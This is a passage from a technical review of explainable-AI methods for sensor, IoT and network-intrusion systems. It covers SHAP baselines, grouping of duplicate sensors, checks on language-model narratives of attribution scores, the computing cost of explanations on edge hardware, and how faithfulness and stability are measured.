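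Readable models can also do well on sensor data with a strong time pattern. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. SARIMAX, a traditional statistical model that combines recent values with a yearly pattern, had an average error of 20.1 kilowatt-hours. XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees that is harder to read, had an average error of 20.6 kilowatt-hours, but it made fewer large errors and explained 69% of the variation, compared with 55% for SARIMAX.

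A model with a simple structure is still hard to understand if its inputs are obscure. A maintenance worker can check a rule about temperature, but may get little from a rule about the kurtosis of a vibration signal, a statistic that describes how extreme the signal's peaks are. A decision tree with thousands of branches is also too large for anyone to follow in full. Interpretable models suit tasks with a modest number of meaningful inputs, and developers should try one for such tasks before adding a post-hoc method.

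### Baselines, lagged readings and duplicate sensors

Changing the baseline can change a ranking even when the model and the alarm reading stay the same. Suppose staff load the cold room every afternoon, so the usual temperature at that hour is 7 °C instead of 4 °C. With 7 °C and 60% humidity as the baseline, the starting score is 0.30. Temperature alone raises it to 0.50, humidity alone also raises it to 0.50, and the two together raise it to 0.80. Temperature and humidity now have SHAP values of 0.25 each, so they are equally important, whereas temperature was two and a half times as important as humidity with the 4 °C baseline.

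Both answers are correct. A food inspector probably cares about the difference from safe storage conditions, and an operator may want to know what was unusual for that hour. An average of all past data can serve neither of them. It might also describe a state that never occurs, such as "60% on" for a compressor that is either on or off. Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient-based programs use zero as the reference, and a raw zero from a sensor may mean 0 °C, no movement or a disconnected wire. They argue that anyone who publishes attributions should report such choices with the scores.

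A model that detects developing faults often receives a window of recent readings, so one thermometer may supply ten inputs, one for each of the last ten seconds. These readings are nearly identical, and SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among them, but an operator usually wants a single score for the thermometer.

Adding up the ten scores afterwards can give a different answer from treating the thermometer as one input throughout. Suppose two lagged temperatures and one humidity reading add 0.30 to the model's output only when all three are high. Ordinary SHAP gives each input 0.10, so temperature gets 0.20 and humidity gets 0.10. If the software groups the two temperatures before computing the scores, each sensor gets 0.15. Without grouping, a sensor can get more credit simply because the developer supplied more of its readings.

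In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) tested a grouping method of the same name on data from a small working water-treatment plant. Their neural network received 69 values for each of ten seconds, or 690 inputs. ShaTS grouped these inputs by sensor or actuator, by treatment stage, or by second. They compared ShaTS with KernelSHAP scores that they added up afterwards, on the 21 attacks that the network had detected.

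| What the method had to identify | ShaTS | KernelSHAP, summed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked sensor or actuator | 14 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| The attacked stage of the process | 19 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

For an attack on one sensor in the reverse-osmosis stage, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the credit, while the summed scores gave it 17.8%, about the same as two unrelated sensors. Grouping by second also showed more clearly when an attack was ending, as the influence moved to the oldest readings in the window.

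Some of this advantage may come from easier estimation. ShaTS estimated 44 values for the sensors and actuators, while KernelSHAP estimated 690 from 3,428 sampled combinations. The result still supports grouping in practice, because engineers face the same limits on sampling. The test also scores methods on whether they name the attacked component, which isn't always the one whose data the network used to detect the attack. In one attack on a valve, ShaTS ranked a tank's water-level sensor first. The test counted this as a mistake, but the ranking was an accurate account of the model if the network detected the attack from the water level.

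Duplicate sensors cause a similar problem. Suppose the owner of the cold room installs a second thermometer beside the first. Both always give the same reading, and the model uses their average. Shapley values satisfy symmetry, which means that inputs with the same effect in every combination get the same value. The temperature's 0.50 therefore becomes 0.25 for each thermometer. With three thermometers, each gets about 0.17 and humidity moves to the top of the chart with 0.20, even though the room and the alarm score haven't changed.

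If a model uses only one of two identical thermometers, the credit each thermometer gets depends on how the explanation software fills in unknown readings. If the software fills them in without regard to the known readings, the unused thermometer gets zero credit, but the software has to run the model on impossible cases, such as 10 °C on one thermometer and 4 °C on its twin. If the software uses only realistic cases, either reading reveals the other, so the thermometers share the credit even though the model ignores one. An engineer checking what the model uses would want the unused thermometer to get zero, but an engineer looking for any sensor that carries information about the fault might prefer the shared score.

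Nanduri and colleagues removed one obvious duplicate from their building data by keeping only one of two inputs, the year of construction or the building's age. But they represented building type with a separate yes-or-no input for each type. In their neural network, the inputs for residential and commercial buildings had average scores of 2.40 and 2.38, while floor area had only 0.51. Since every building has exactly one type, filling in these inputs separately can create a building that is both residential and commercial, or neither. This may partly explain the large scores. Their random forest, trained on the same data, relied most on floor area.

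Grouping duplicate sensors is often safer than removing one. If two thermometers normally agree, a difference between their readings can reveal a fault, and a developer who removes one thermometer loses that check.

### Putting scores into words

Developers increasingly have a large language model turn attribution scores into sentences. Nanduri and colleagues' system first trains a neural network on energy data and runs SHAP and LIME. It then collects the model's type and prediction, the top inputs, the direction in which each pushed the output, and scores for the explanation's quality. The system uses a fixed prompt to request five short points from the language model: an overview of the plot, the key findings, the most important inputs, how the model makes decisions, and potential problems or biases.

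SHAP scores for one building do not establish how a model makes decisions in general, and they contain no information about whether the training data were biased. A language model can therefore answer the last two requests only by drawing on general knowledge or guessing. Nanduri and colleagues measured the quality of the SHAP scores but reported no test of the sentences.

People can also misdescribe the numbers. In one case from the power-system data, the network missed a fault. The average output was 0.445, where 1 means a fault. Five of the six readings lowered the output and one raised it, leaving it at about zero. These contributions added up correctly, and SHAP showed which readings had led the network to miss the fault. The researchers nevertheless write that the contributions seemed to point towards a fault, and suggest that the explanation may not have reproduced the network's decision.

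Lukassen and colleagues give a complete example of generated text about household electricity use. An XGBoost model forecast 175.44 kilowatt-hours for the coming week, against a baseline of 152. The language model was given SHAP scores that included −8.12 for the week of the year and +2.89 for a public holiday. It generated a correct description of both effects, but added two possible reasons for them: autumn weather may reduce the need for heating and cooling, and people often spend more time at home on holidays. These reasons might be true of the household, but they did not come from the attribution, because the forecasting model had no input for weather or for who was at home.

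The scores listed in the example add up to 5.35, but the forecast is 23.44 above the baseline. If the figures are right, the four older weeks missing from the list must account for the other 18.09. The generated text presents last week's consumption as the main driver, at about 12 kilowatt-hours, and omits the older weeks.

Readers cannot detect such problems from the fluency of the text. Lukassen and colleagues had two language models rate 660 explanations on a five-point scale. Texts based on SHAP or LIME averaged 4.28, and texts written without any attribution averaged 4.24. People might rate the texts differently, but the results suggest that attribution can add very little to how convincing an explanation is.

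*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), a study outside the IoT, measured how often language models get the direction of an effect wrong. Five models were given SHAP scores for decisions about credit, employment and education. Their explanations had the direction right between 71% and 99% of the time, and the two smallest models did worst. Most errors were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the scores. In 37 of 39 cases where having one to five years of experience counted in an employee's favour, one small model wrote that it counted against them. If high humidity happened to lower a cold-room model's score, a language model that associates humidity with spoiled food might make the same mistake and write that humidity raised the score.

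The best model in that study made few such errors, so a stronger model is one remedy, but it may not be available where a small computer near the sensors has to generate the text. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks that would work with any model. Every input named in the text must appear in the list supplied, each stated direction must match the sign of the score, and the text must mention the largest contributor. They developed the checks after a small language model explaining a loan decision reversed the direction of three factors, although the prompt had included the correct signs, and left out the most important factor, the size of the loan. This was a single case, so it gives no failure rate. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) goes further by having one language model extract the ranks, signs and values from the text and send any mismatches back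 for correction.

These checks could still miss the autumn weather, because a program that searches only for the names of known inputs will ignore a cause that was never an input. To catch such a cause, the program would have to extract every cause in the text and reject any that has no matching score, or label it as speculation.

For a routine alarm, a fixed template may be enough: "Temperature (10 °C) added 0.50 to the alarm score and humidity (90%) added 0.20, compared with a normal day." The wording is dull, but a template won't introduce a made-up reason. A language model is more useful when readers need different wording or have further questions. It could also suggest a possible cause, such as a door left open, provided the text presents this as something to check.

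### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what the person wants to know, and then on how much of the model the supplier will disclose.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | How much did each input move the output from the baseline? | Inputs and outputs | Tables with few inputs, or readings grouped by sensor |
| TreeSHAP | The same | Full structure of the trees | Tables of sensor readings or network traffic |
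| Gradient-based SHAP | The same | Weights of the neural network | Images, raw signals and long windows of readings |
| LIME | Which inputs affect the output near this reading? | Inputs and outputs | Tables, or images divided into patches |
| Class activation map | Which part of the image or signal supported the output? | Internal responses, and gradients for Grad-CAM | Images, sound and vibration |
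| Counterfactual | What change would have altered the output? | Inputs and outputs; gradients help | Tables with inputs that somebody can adjust |
| Minimal reason | Which readings were enough to guarantee the output? | Full structure of the model | Tables used with tree-based models |
| Short rule list or small tree | How does the model reach every output? | The model itself | A modest number of meaningful inputs |

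## What does an explanation cost, and where should it be computed?

An explanation method can suit the question and the model but still be too slow or need too much memory for the computer that has to run it. Much of the computation comes from running the model repeatedly. KernelSHAP and LIME often run it a thousand times or more for one explanation. If a prediction takes a fifth of a second on a small computer, a thousand in a row take more than three minutes. TreeSHAP and gradient-based methods avoid most of those runs, and the amount of computation they need depends on the model's internal structure.

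### One method, three detectors

In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed TreeSHAP on three models that flag attacks in IoT traffic. The data came from CICIoT2023, a public dataset recorded on a network of 105 devices under 33 kinds of attack, with 39 features per record. Tolay removed exact duplicates, which made up 55% of the records, so that no test record also appeared in the training data.

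The models were a single decision tree, a random forest of 150 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 shallower trees. The table gives their F1 scores on a test set with equal numbers of attack and normal records. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Model | F1 | Time to explain 5,000 records | Time to explain one record | Time to predict one record |
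|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.981 | 5.6 s | 1.3 ms | 0.05 ms |
| Random forest | 0.983 | 700.8 s | 126 ms | 14 ms |
| XGBoost | 0.984 | 1.47 s | 3.3 ms | 0.27 ms |

The three models detect attacks about equally well, but explaining 5,000 records took 476 times as long for the random forest as for XGBoost. Tree depth is a likely reason, because TreeSHAP's running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. The forest's trees could be up to 20 levels deep, compared with 8 for XGBoost, and the saved forest was 25 times as large as the saved XGBoost model.

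Explaining many records together cuts XGBoost's time per record from 3.3 to 0.3 milliseconds but does not speed up the forest. On a gateway that explains each alarm as it arrives, the two would therefore differ 38-fold in speed, and the single decision tree would be the fastest of all.

The forest still has advantages. It raised false alarms on 0.23% of normal records, half XGBoost's rate, and its explanations changed less when the input changed slightly. At about seven explanations a second, it could keep up with occasional alarms but not with a large number at once. Tolay projects that explaining all 3.1 million records in the full test set would take 120 hours for the forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost.

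Expressing explanation time as a multiple of prediction time can reverse the ranking of models. For one record, the multiple is 9 for the forest, 12 for XGBoost and 25 for the decision tree. The forest has the lowest multiple, although its explanation took 100 times as long as the tree's. The tree's multiple is high only because its predictions are so fast.

The multiple also depends on how many records the computer handles at once. The forest needs 14 milliseconds to predict one record and only 25 to predict 5,000, but each explanation takes about the same time in both cases, so the multiple rises from 9 to 28,217. An operator waiting for an explanation needs to know the delay in milliseconds, and an engineer planning a gateway needs to know the number of explanations per second.

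Tolay ran these tests on a Windows computer with a 10-core Intel processor and 32 GB of memory, and the 5,000-record explanation times each come from a single run. The choice of model can greatly affect explanation time, but we can't tell from these results how long any of the three models would take on a gateway.

### A Raspberry Pi in an apple cold room

*Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda, 2026) reports measurements of explanations computed on small hardware in use. The forecasting system ran in May and June 2026 in an experimental cold room in Stellenbosch, South Africa, which held 54 crates of apples. Every five minutes, sensors sent readings by long-range radio to a gateway, which passed them to a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer with 4 GB of memory that is about the size of a credit card. The Pi did all the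 processing, without a cloud service.

A neural network on the Pi forecast the temperature at the next reading. The system counted a forecast outside the range from −0.5 to 1 °C as a break in the cold chain, and ran a gradient-based version of SHAP only on those forecasts. After two weeks the researchers moved half the apples and the sensors to another room and deliberately caused breaks. Over 24 days the system made 5,619 forecasts and explained the 631 (11%) that predicted breaks.

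A prediction took about 555 milliseconds. Roughly half of that was spent receiving and passing messages inside the Pi, and running the neural network took 228 milliseconds. SHAP added about 195 milliseconds, so an explained forecast was ready in about three quarters of a second, and the next reading was five minutes away. These times leave out the link from the gateway to the Pi because the two devices' clocks were out of sync, which made some of the calculated delays negative.

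SHAP also added little to processor and energy use. Average processor use was 1.89% in cycles without SHAP and 2.42% in cycles with it, an increase of 28% but only about half a percentage point. The Pi and gateway together drew about 8 watts, almost all of it just to stay switched on. Taguta and colleagues did not meter SHAP separately, but at 8 watts a 195-millisecond calculation uses about 1.6 joules, compared with 2,400 joules for the whole five minutes. SHAP's memory use is unknown because they sampled memory just before it ran.

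Keeping the system running was harder than computing the explanations. It was available 86.31% of the time and made no predictions for 79.1 hours:

| Fault | Hours without predictions |
|---|---|
| A changed network address stopped the gateway forwarding readings | 48.7 |
| A sensor battery ran out | 16.9 |
| The Pi's power cable failed | 12.0 |
| A sensor battery ran low | 1.5 |

The internet connection also failed for 22.4 hours, but the Pi carried on predicting because it did not need the connection.

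The design had another weakness that SHAP could not reveal. The system made a prediction only when a reading arrived from the vibration sensor, so it would stop predicting if that sensor failed. SHAP consistently ranked vibration among the least important inputs, which was a fair description of the neural network but not of the whole system.

This deployment shows that a Raspberry Pi can compute explanations of a small neural network's forecasts every few minutes. It provides weaker evidence about commercial storage, where staff open doors and move produce, and little about cameras or network traffic, which generate far more data.

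### On the device, at the edge or in the cloud

The delay before an explanation arrives is the computing time plus the communication time. Computing the explanation on a small device avoids communication but is slow, while a distant cloud server computes quickly but adds communication time. In *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, Singh and Roy (2026) compared the options and added another, in which edge servers reuse earlier explanations.

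| Where the explanation comes from | Average delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| The device itself | 127 ms | 58 |
| The cloud | 95 ms | 72 |
| An edge server | 68 ms | 98 |
| Edge servers that reuse explanations | 42 ms | 187 |

In the reported tests, the edge server was faster than both the device and the cloud. The result would differ with a slower local network or a model that needs a large cloud machine.

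Where an explanation is computed affects privacy as well as delay. Karras and colleagues point out that a device can explain its outputs without sending private data anywhere, whereas a cloud service can draw on information from many sites but brings privacy risks. A system can also provide a simple explanation at the edge and a detailed one from the cloud, though the developer then has to coordinate the two. According to Karras and colleagues, most developers choose case by case, without a principled method.

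They also criticise research on cities and farms for assuming a reliable connection. In the apple cold room, a cloud service would have delivered no explanations during the 22.4 hours without internet, and many farms have worse connections.

Memory can limit where an explanation is computed. When Franco de la Peña and colleagues applied KernelSHAP to their water-treatment detector, larger settings often exceeded the 16 GB of memory on their graphics processor, while ShaTS, their grouping method, stayed within the limit. Grouping can therefore determine whether an on-site computer has enough memory.

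An edge node is a sensible default for explaining individual alarms, since it is close to the sensors and usually has mains power. The cloud suits global explanations, which draw on a long history and are not needed immediately.

### Reusing earlier explanations

Many connected devices see nearly the same input again and again. A camera on a production line may photograph the same kind of scratch a hundred times a day, and computing a new explanation each time is wasteful. Singh and Roy store explanations in a cache on the edge server. When a request arrives, the server looks for a stored explanation that meets four conditions:

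- its input was similar enough to the new one;
- the model gave both inputs the same output;
- the model has not changed since, or the explanation passes a check against the new version;
- the explanation is accurate enough for the person asking.

If no stored explanation qualifies, the system computes a new one and stores it. In the tests, the system found a match for 72% of requests. This cut the average delay to 42 milliseconds, compared with 68 for an edge server without a cache.

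The cached system's explanations were slightly less accurate than fresh ones from the cloud. Singh and Roy define fidelity as one minus the average difference between the model's outputs and those of the simple model that serves as its explanation. The cached system scored 0.923 and the cloud scored 0.945, so the cached system's average error was 40% larger (0.077 compared with 0.055). They describe the two scores as statistically equivalent, but their 95% confidence interval for the cached system, 0.915 to 0.931, excludes the cloud's score.

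Cached explanations also go out of date when developers retrain the model, which happened every six hours in these tests. To check a cached explanation, the server makes 15 altered copies of the new input and compares the model's outputs with those the explanation predicts. This check caught 95.5% of the invalid explanations and took about 3% of the computation needed to produce new ones. Without it, fidelity fell to 0.887.

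Singh and Roy describe their tests as three real-world deployments: quality control with 150 devices, a fleet of 80 vehicles, and the monitoring of 200 patients. They name no factory, fleet operator, hospital or dataset. They ran each experiment for 24 hours, repeated it five times, compared their system with four alternatives, and varied the number of devices from 10 to 1,000, which would be hard to do with vehicles on the road or patients on a ward. The computers were probably real, since the paper lists Raspberry Pis and servers with graphics processors, but the inputs were more likely recorded or simulated. The timings are useful as laboratory results, but they don't show that caching has worked in a factory or hospital.

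Caching also helps least with unusual events. A fault nobody has seen before has no close match in the cache, so the operator has to wait for a new explanation. Singh and Roy advise against caching where fewer than 30% of requests would find a match, and warn that stored explanations can reveal sensitive information. The explanation shown for one patient might describe another patient with similar readings. The display should at least mark reused explanations.

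### Explanations on a microcontroller

Many sensors have less computing power than a Raspberry Pi. TinyML is machine learning on microcontrollers, small chips that often run on batteries. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) planned for a typical chip with 512 kB of working memory, about one eight-thousandth of what the Pi in the cold room had. They set aside 64 kB for system software, 64 kB for the program's temporary data and 200 kB for the model, which leaves 184 kB for explanations.

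LIME would keep such a chip busy with repeated predictions, so the study focused on methods that need only one. It used a neural network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types, and tested 67 ways of producing a heatmap from the internal responses the network had already computed. Most were variants of the class activation map. Some kept only the strongest areas, some reduced the map to black and white, and others shrank it.

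The plain map, a grid of seven by seven cells, had the highest fidelity score, 0.94, and the lowest estimated resource use. Shrinking it to a single cell gave a perfect stability score but a fidelity of only 0.05. One cell colours the whole photograph evenly, so the explanation never changes and is no use to a doctor. A five-by-five version needed an estimated 9 kB instead of 27.6 kB but took slightly longer, because the software had to resize the map.

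Dehghani and colleagues ran their tests on their own computer, not on a microcontroller, and assumed the model's memory use. On that computer, 16 images took about 45 milliseconds. Their cost score combines running time and estimated memory but leaves out energy. No clinician reviewed the heatmaps, and the network classified only 67% of the test images correctly. The methods are worth trying on a microcontroller, but the study doesn't establish that they would work there.

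Tests on real chips are possible. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) reports the time and energy that predictions took on an ESP32-S3, a common microcontroller, though it did not test explanations. It also reports that, by default, the software that runs the neural network reuses a layer's memory as soon as no later layer needs it. This matters for heatmaps such as class activation maps, which need the results of a late layer after the prediction has finished. The chip may have overwritten those results by then, so a developer would have to reserve memory to keep them.

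For many sensors, it is easier for the microcontroller to make the prediction and send the input to the gateway, which computes the explanation. This works for a few temperature readings but less well for photographs, which take a lot of energy to transmit and may be private.

### Explaining only some of the outputs

The cold-room system saved computation by explaining only the breaks it predicted. The weakness of this approach, called selective explanation, is that breaks the model misses go unexplained. The neural network's forecasts were off by only 0.2 °C on average, but it predicted sharp rises poorly. If it forecast a normal temperature just before a sharp rise, the system computed no explanation, although an operator would later want to know why there had been no warning.

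Tolay measured this problem on the network traffic. On the balanced test set, explaining only the alarms cut the work by about 51% but covered none of the missed attacks, because the model had labelled them normal. Explaining only uncertain cases, with an attack probability between 40% and 60%, cut the work by more than 99.5% but covered almost no attacks, whether detected or missed. The models were usually confident even when they missed an attack.

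A third policy explains every alarm, plus any record that the model classifies as normal but whose attack probability exceeds a very low threshold. For each model, Tolay chose a threshold exceeded by 90% or 95% of the attacks that the model had missed in a separate dataset. For XGBoost, the 95% threshold was an attack probability of 0.65%.

| Model | Work saved at about 90% coverage of missed attacks | Work saved at about 95% coverage |
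|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Random forest | 31.2% | 22.6% |
| XGBoost | 32.2% | 23.5% |

These savings are for the balanced test set. In the full test set, where 95% of records are attacks, they shrink to 3.3–3.7% at 90% coverage and 1.7–2.6% at 95% coverage, because the policy has to explain nearly every attack.

Most real networks have the opposite mix, with few attacks and mostly normal traffic, so both the savings and the waste would be larger. Tolay's figures imply that, at 95% coverage, the XGBoost policy explains about 53% of all normal records. If 10,000 of a network's million records were attacks, XGBoost would miss about 280 of them. Explaining only the alarms would take about 14,000 explanations. Covering 95% of the missed attacks as well would raise the total to about 537,000, and nobody would know which of the extra half-million explanations belonged to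 attacks.

Saving the inputs and computing explanations for missed events later, when somebody asks, would usually use fewer resources. At four bytes per value, a million records with 39 features take up about 156 MB. The operator must also keep the version of the model that was running at the time. The system can then reserve immediate explanations for alarms, which somebody has to act on straight away.

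### Costs that studies leave out

Measurements as detailed as those from the cold room are rare. Karras and colleagues found that researchers often use demanding explanation methods on small devices without accounting for delay, memory or energy. Most of the smart-city systems they reviewed used SHAP or LIME, and fewer than 10% of studies evaluated how much energy the explanations consumed. Energy use could determine whether explanations are practical on a battery-powered sensor.

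They conclude that KernelSHAP and similar methods are too slow for real-time explanations on edge devices. This is reasonable for methods that run the model thousands of times, but not for every form of SHAP, since one took 195 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi.

Karras and colleagues propose two measures that future studies should report. The first is the Computational Complexity Score:

CCS = *w*₁ × (explanation time ÷ prediction time) + *w*₂ × (explanation energy ÷ energy budget)

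The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1 and reflect whether speed or energy matters more. The second is the Memory Footprint Ratio:

MFR = (model's peak memory + explainer's peak memory) ÷ available memory × 100%

Under the assumptions for the skin-lesion network, the model needs 200 kB and the plain heatmap 27.6 kB. Together they use 59% of the 384 kB the chip has left after the system software and temporary data, so the explanation should fit.

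The survey later defines both measures differently. The second CCS is the base-10 logarithm of explanation time divided by prediction time, with no energy term. The second MFR divides the explainer's memory by the model's. This gives 0.14 for the skin-lesion network but doesn't show whether the two fit on the chip together. Two studies could therefore use different formulas under the same name. Karras and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the measures on physical hardware.

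Both versions of CCS also have the problem that comes from expressing explanation time as a multiple of prediction time. For a single record in Tolay's test, the logarithmic version gives 0.95 for the random forest, 1.09 for XGBoost and 1.41 for the decision tree, so the slowest explanation gets the best score. The energy term in the first version would rarely correct this, because it stays below 1 as long as the explanation fits the energy budget, while the time term can reach the thousands.

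Engineers would learn more from measurements of the time in milliseconds, peak memory and energy in joules that each explanation requires on a named device. For SHAP, the cold-room study reports only the time.

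## Do explanations show what the model relied on?

An explanation can be quick and cheap to compute and still be wrong about the model. It can also describe the model correctly and mislead people about the world. Suppose a model warns that the compressor in a cold room is about to fail, and an explanation gives most of the credit to a rise in temperature. An operator might take this to support any of three claims:

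- The explanation matches the model: the warning depended mainly on the temperature reading.
- The model matches the world: a rise in temperature is a reliable sign of a failing compressor.
- The input caused the event: the warm air is making the compressor fail.

The explanation could correctly show that the model relied on room temperature to predict compressor failure, and the prediction could be accurate, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the warm room causes the failure. The room warms up because the compressor is failing. An operator who cooled the room with ice would stop the warning but leave the compressor broken.

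Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model relied on. Even a bad model can have a faithful explanation, which accurately describes the model's mistakes.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a neural network's output to check against, so they test an explanation by replacing the inputs it ranks highly with ordinary values and measuring how much the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change more than it does when they replace randomly chosen inputs.

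Faithfulness correlation extends the test to the whole list of scores:

corr( Σ φᵢ , *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*_B) )

Here *B* is a randomly chosen set of inputs, *x*_B is a copy of the record with those inputs replaced, and the sum adds the scores φᵢ of the inputs in *B*. The test draws many such sets and checks whether replacing those with higher total scores causes larger falls in the output.

In the cold-room alarm used earlier to explain SHAP, warm, humid air raised the score from 0.10 to 0.80. The table shows how the score changes when one reading at a time returns to its normal value.

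| Reading replaced | SHAP score | Fall in the alarm score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Humidity | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Vibration | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.99. An explanation that swapped the scores for temperature and vibration would get −0.99. Correlation does not measure the size of the scores, so an explanation that gave temperature 0.05 and humidity 0.02 would also get 0.99.

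Replacing inputs one at a time can miss what a model relies on. Suppose an alarm sounds when either of two thermometers reads above 8 °C. If both do, replacing one reading changes nothing because the other still triggers the alarm, but replacing both with readings of 8 °C or lower silences it. This is why the sets in the formula can contain several inputs.

A harder problem is that replacing one field in a network traffic record with its average can produce a record that could never occur, such as one whose average packet is longer than its longest packet. Explanation methods often create such records too. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) examine the consequences in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. They prove that if an explainer queries only records that obey a stated set of rules, it gives the same explanation for any two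 models that behave identically on those records. If the explainer breaks the rules, two detectors could agree on every record that real traffic can produce and still get different explanations.

They then compared ordinary LIME with a version whose altered copies followed network protocol rules, using three types of model on each of four intrusion datasets. The faithfulness correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 cases, including all four neural networks, whose average fell from 0.28 to −0.07.

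LIME's lower faithfulness score with realistic copies could reflect either worse explanations or a flawed test. The test replaced the top-ranked inputs with averages, which can break the same rules, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues have not yet measured how often it did.

### How much explanations change

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the output stays the same. A common measure of stability is the Jaccard similarity between the five highest-ranked features before and after the change. It is the number of features the two lists share, divided by the number of distinct features across both. Suppose the first list is packet rate, header length, average packet size, protocol and time between packets, and the second has total size instead of protocol. The lists share four of six distinct features, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. Scores range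 from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

Tolay measured the stability of TreeSHAP on the three attack detectors whose explanation times differed widely, using 50 attack records and 50 normal ones. Tolay made small changes to nine traffic measurements, on a scale of 1% of each measurement's interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values). Tolay counted a changed record only if the model's classification stayed the same and its predicted attack probability moved by no more than 0.05.

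| Model | Top-five overlap (Jaccard) | Agreement in ranking | Agreement in direction | Change in size of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

A value of 1 means perfect agreement for the first three measures, and 0 means no change for the last. In a typical comparison, XGBoost kept four of its top five inputs, while the decision tree and the forest kept all five. XGBoost's lower overlap is unlikely to be due to which records Tolay chose, since its 95% confidence interval (0.76 to 0.80) is well below those of the tree and the forest, which overlap each other. Doubling the size of the changes lowered the overlap to 0.82 for the tree, 0.86 for the forest and 0.75 for XGBoost.

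In all three models, the sizes of the scores changed more for attacks than for normal traffic. For the decision tree, the change was 0.28 for attacks and 0.05 for normal traffic. Operators mostly read explanations of alarms, so an average over all traffic makes those explanations look steadier than they are.

TreeSHAP involves no random sampling, so these changes come from how the models respond to the altered records. If XGBoost weighs its inputs differently after a small change, an explanation that stayed the same would be less faithful. A useless explanation can also easily be stable, as the skin-lesion heatmap with a single cell showed.

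A related property is repeatability, which means that an explainer gives the same answer when run twice on the same input. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that ordinary LIME named the same top inputs on every run in 6 of their 12 cases. When LIME used the rule-abiding copies instead, the average overlap between runs in those cases fell to 0.575. The perfect scores therefore depended on how LIME generated its copies, and an engineer could not take them as a sign that the explanations were right.

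### Four explainers on real security alerts

Most of these studies use attacks that researchers staged in a laboratory. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses alerts from the security team at Tallinn University of Technology. The university's detection software, Suricata, raised them over 60 days in early 2022, and people labelled groups of alerts as important or irrelevant. A neural network trained on 16,000 of these groups correctly classified 3,985 of another 4,000.

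The researchers explained 2,000 of its outputs with LIME, SHAP and two methods designed for neural networks, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The last two use a baseline. Integrated Gradients averages gradients, as in the cold-room example, and DeepLIFT passes contributions backwards, as DeepSHAP does.

| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Maximum sensitivity | Analysts' inputs found |
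|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.362 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.025 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.177 | 34% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.001 | 68% |

Monotonicity, another test of faithfulness, adds inputs in order of importance and checks whether the model's probability changes in line with their importance scores. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation among nearby alerts with the same predicted label, so a lower figure means more stable explanations.

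DeepLIFT did best on all four measures, and Kalakoti and colleagues suggest it as the preferred method for such alerts. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since on El-Mahmoud and colleagues' neural networks SHAP had the highest average faithfulness with the standard settings, at 0.63, and DeepLIFT scored 0.51. The two studies used different data, networks and versions of the test. Kalakoti and colleagues also computed their SHAP scores with software that builds on DeepLIFT, so the large gap they found between SHAP and DeepLIFT is probably partly due to the choice of baseline. A faithfulness test also needs replacement values, and it tends to favour an explainer whose baseline matches them. A developer choosing an explainer would learn more by testing several on their own model than from either ranking.

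The averages also hide poor explanations of individual alerts. Integrated Gradients had a standard deviation of 0.38 around its mean of 0.18, so the correlation was probably negative for many alerts. For those alerts, an analyst would see a ranking that tends to put features with less effect on the output above features with more.

The last column of the table measures agreement with the security team rather than faithfulness to the model. The team named five inputs that it considered important, and the researchers counted how many of them each explainer ranked highly. DeepLIFT found 68%, or between three and four of the five on average. Kalakoti and colleagues treat this as evidence that the explanations are reliable, but a faithful explanation would score lower if the model had relied on an irrelevant detail. A high score is reassuring only if the explanation is already known to be faithful,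 in which case it suggests that the model and the analysts rely on similar evidence.

One of the five inputs comes from another program, which marks unusual groups of alerts as outliers. An explanation that attributes the model's output mostly to this input is accurate, but the analyst still has to find out why the other program marked the alerts as outliers.

### When explainers disagree

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI's minimal reasons on 268 correctly detected attacks from the three mobile-network datasets. Their results show how far two explanations of one model can differ.

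| Dataset | Inputs available | Inputs in a SHAP explanation | Inputs in a minimal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD: floods and port scans | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA: attacks on 4G and 5G signalling | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP: attacks on session control | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

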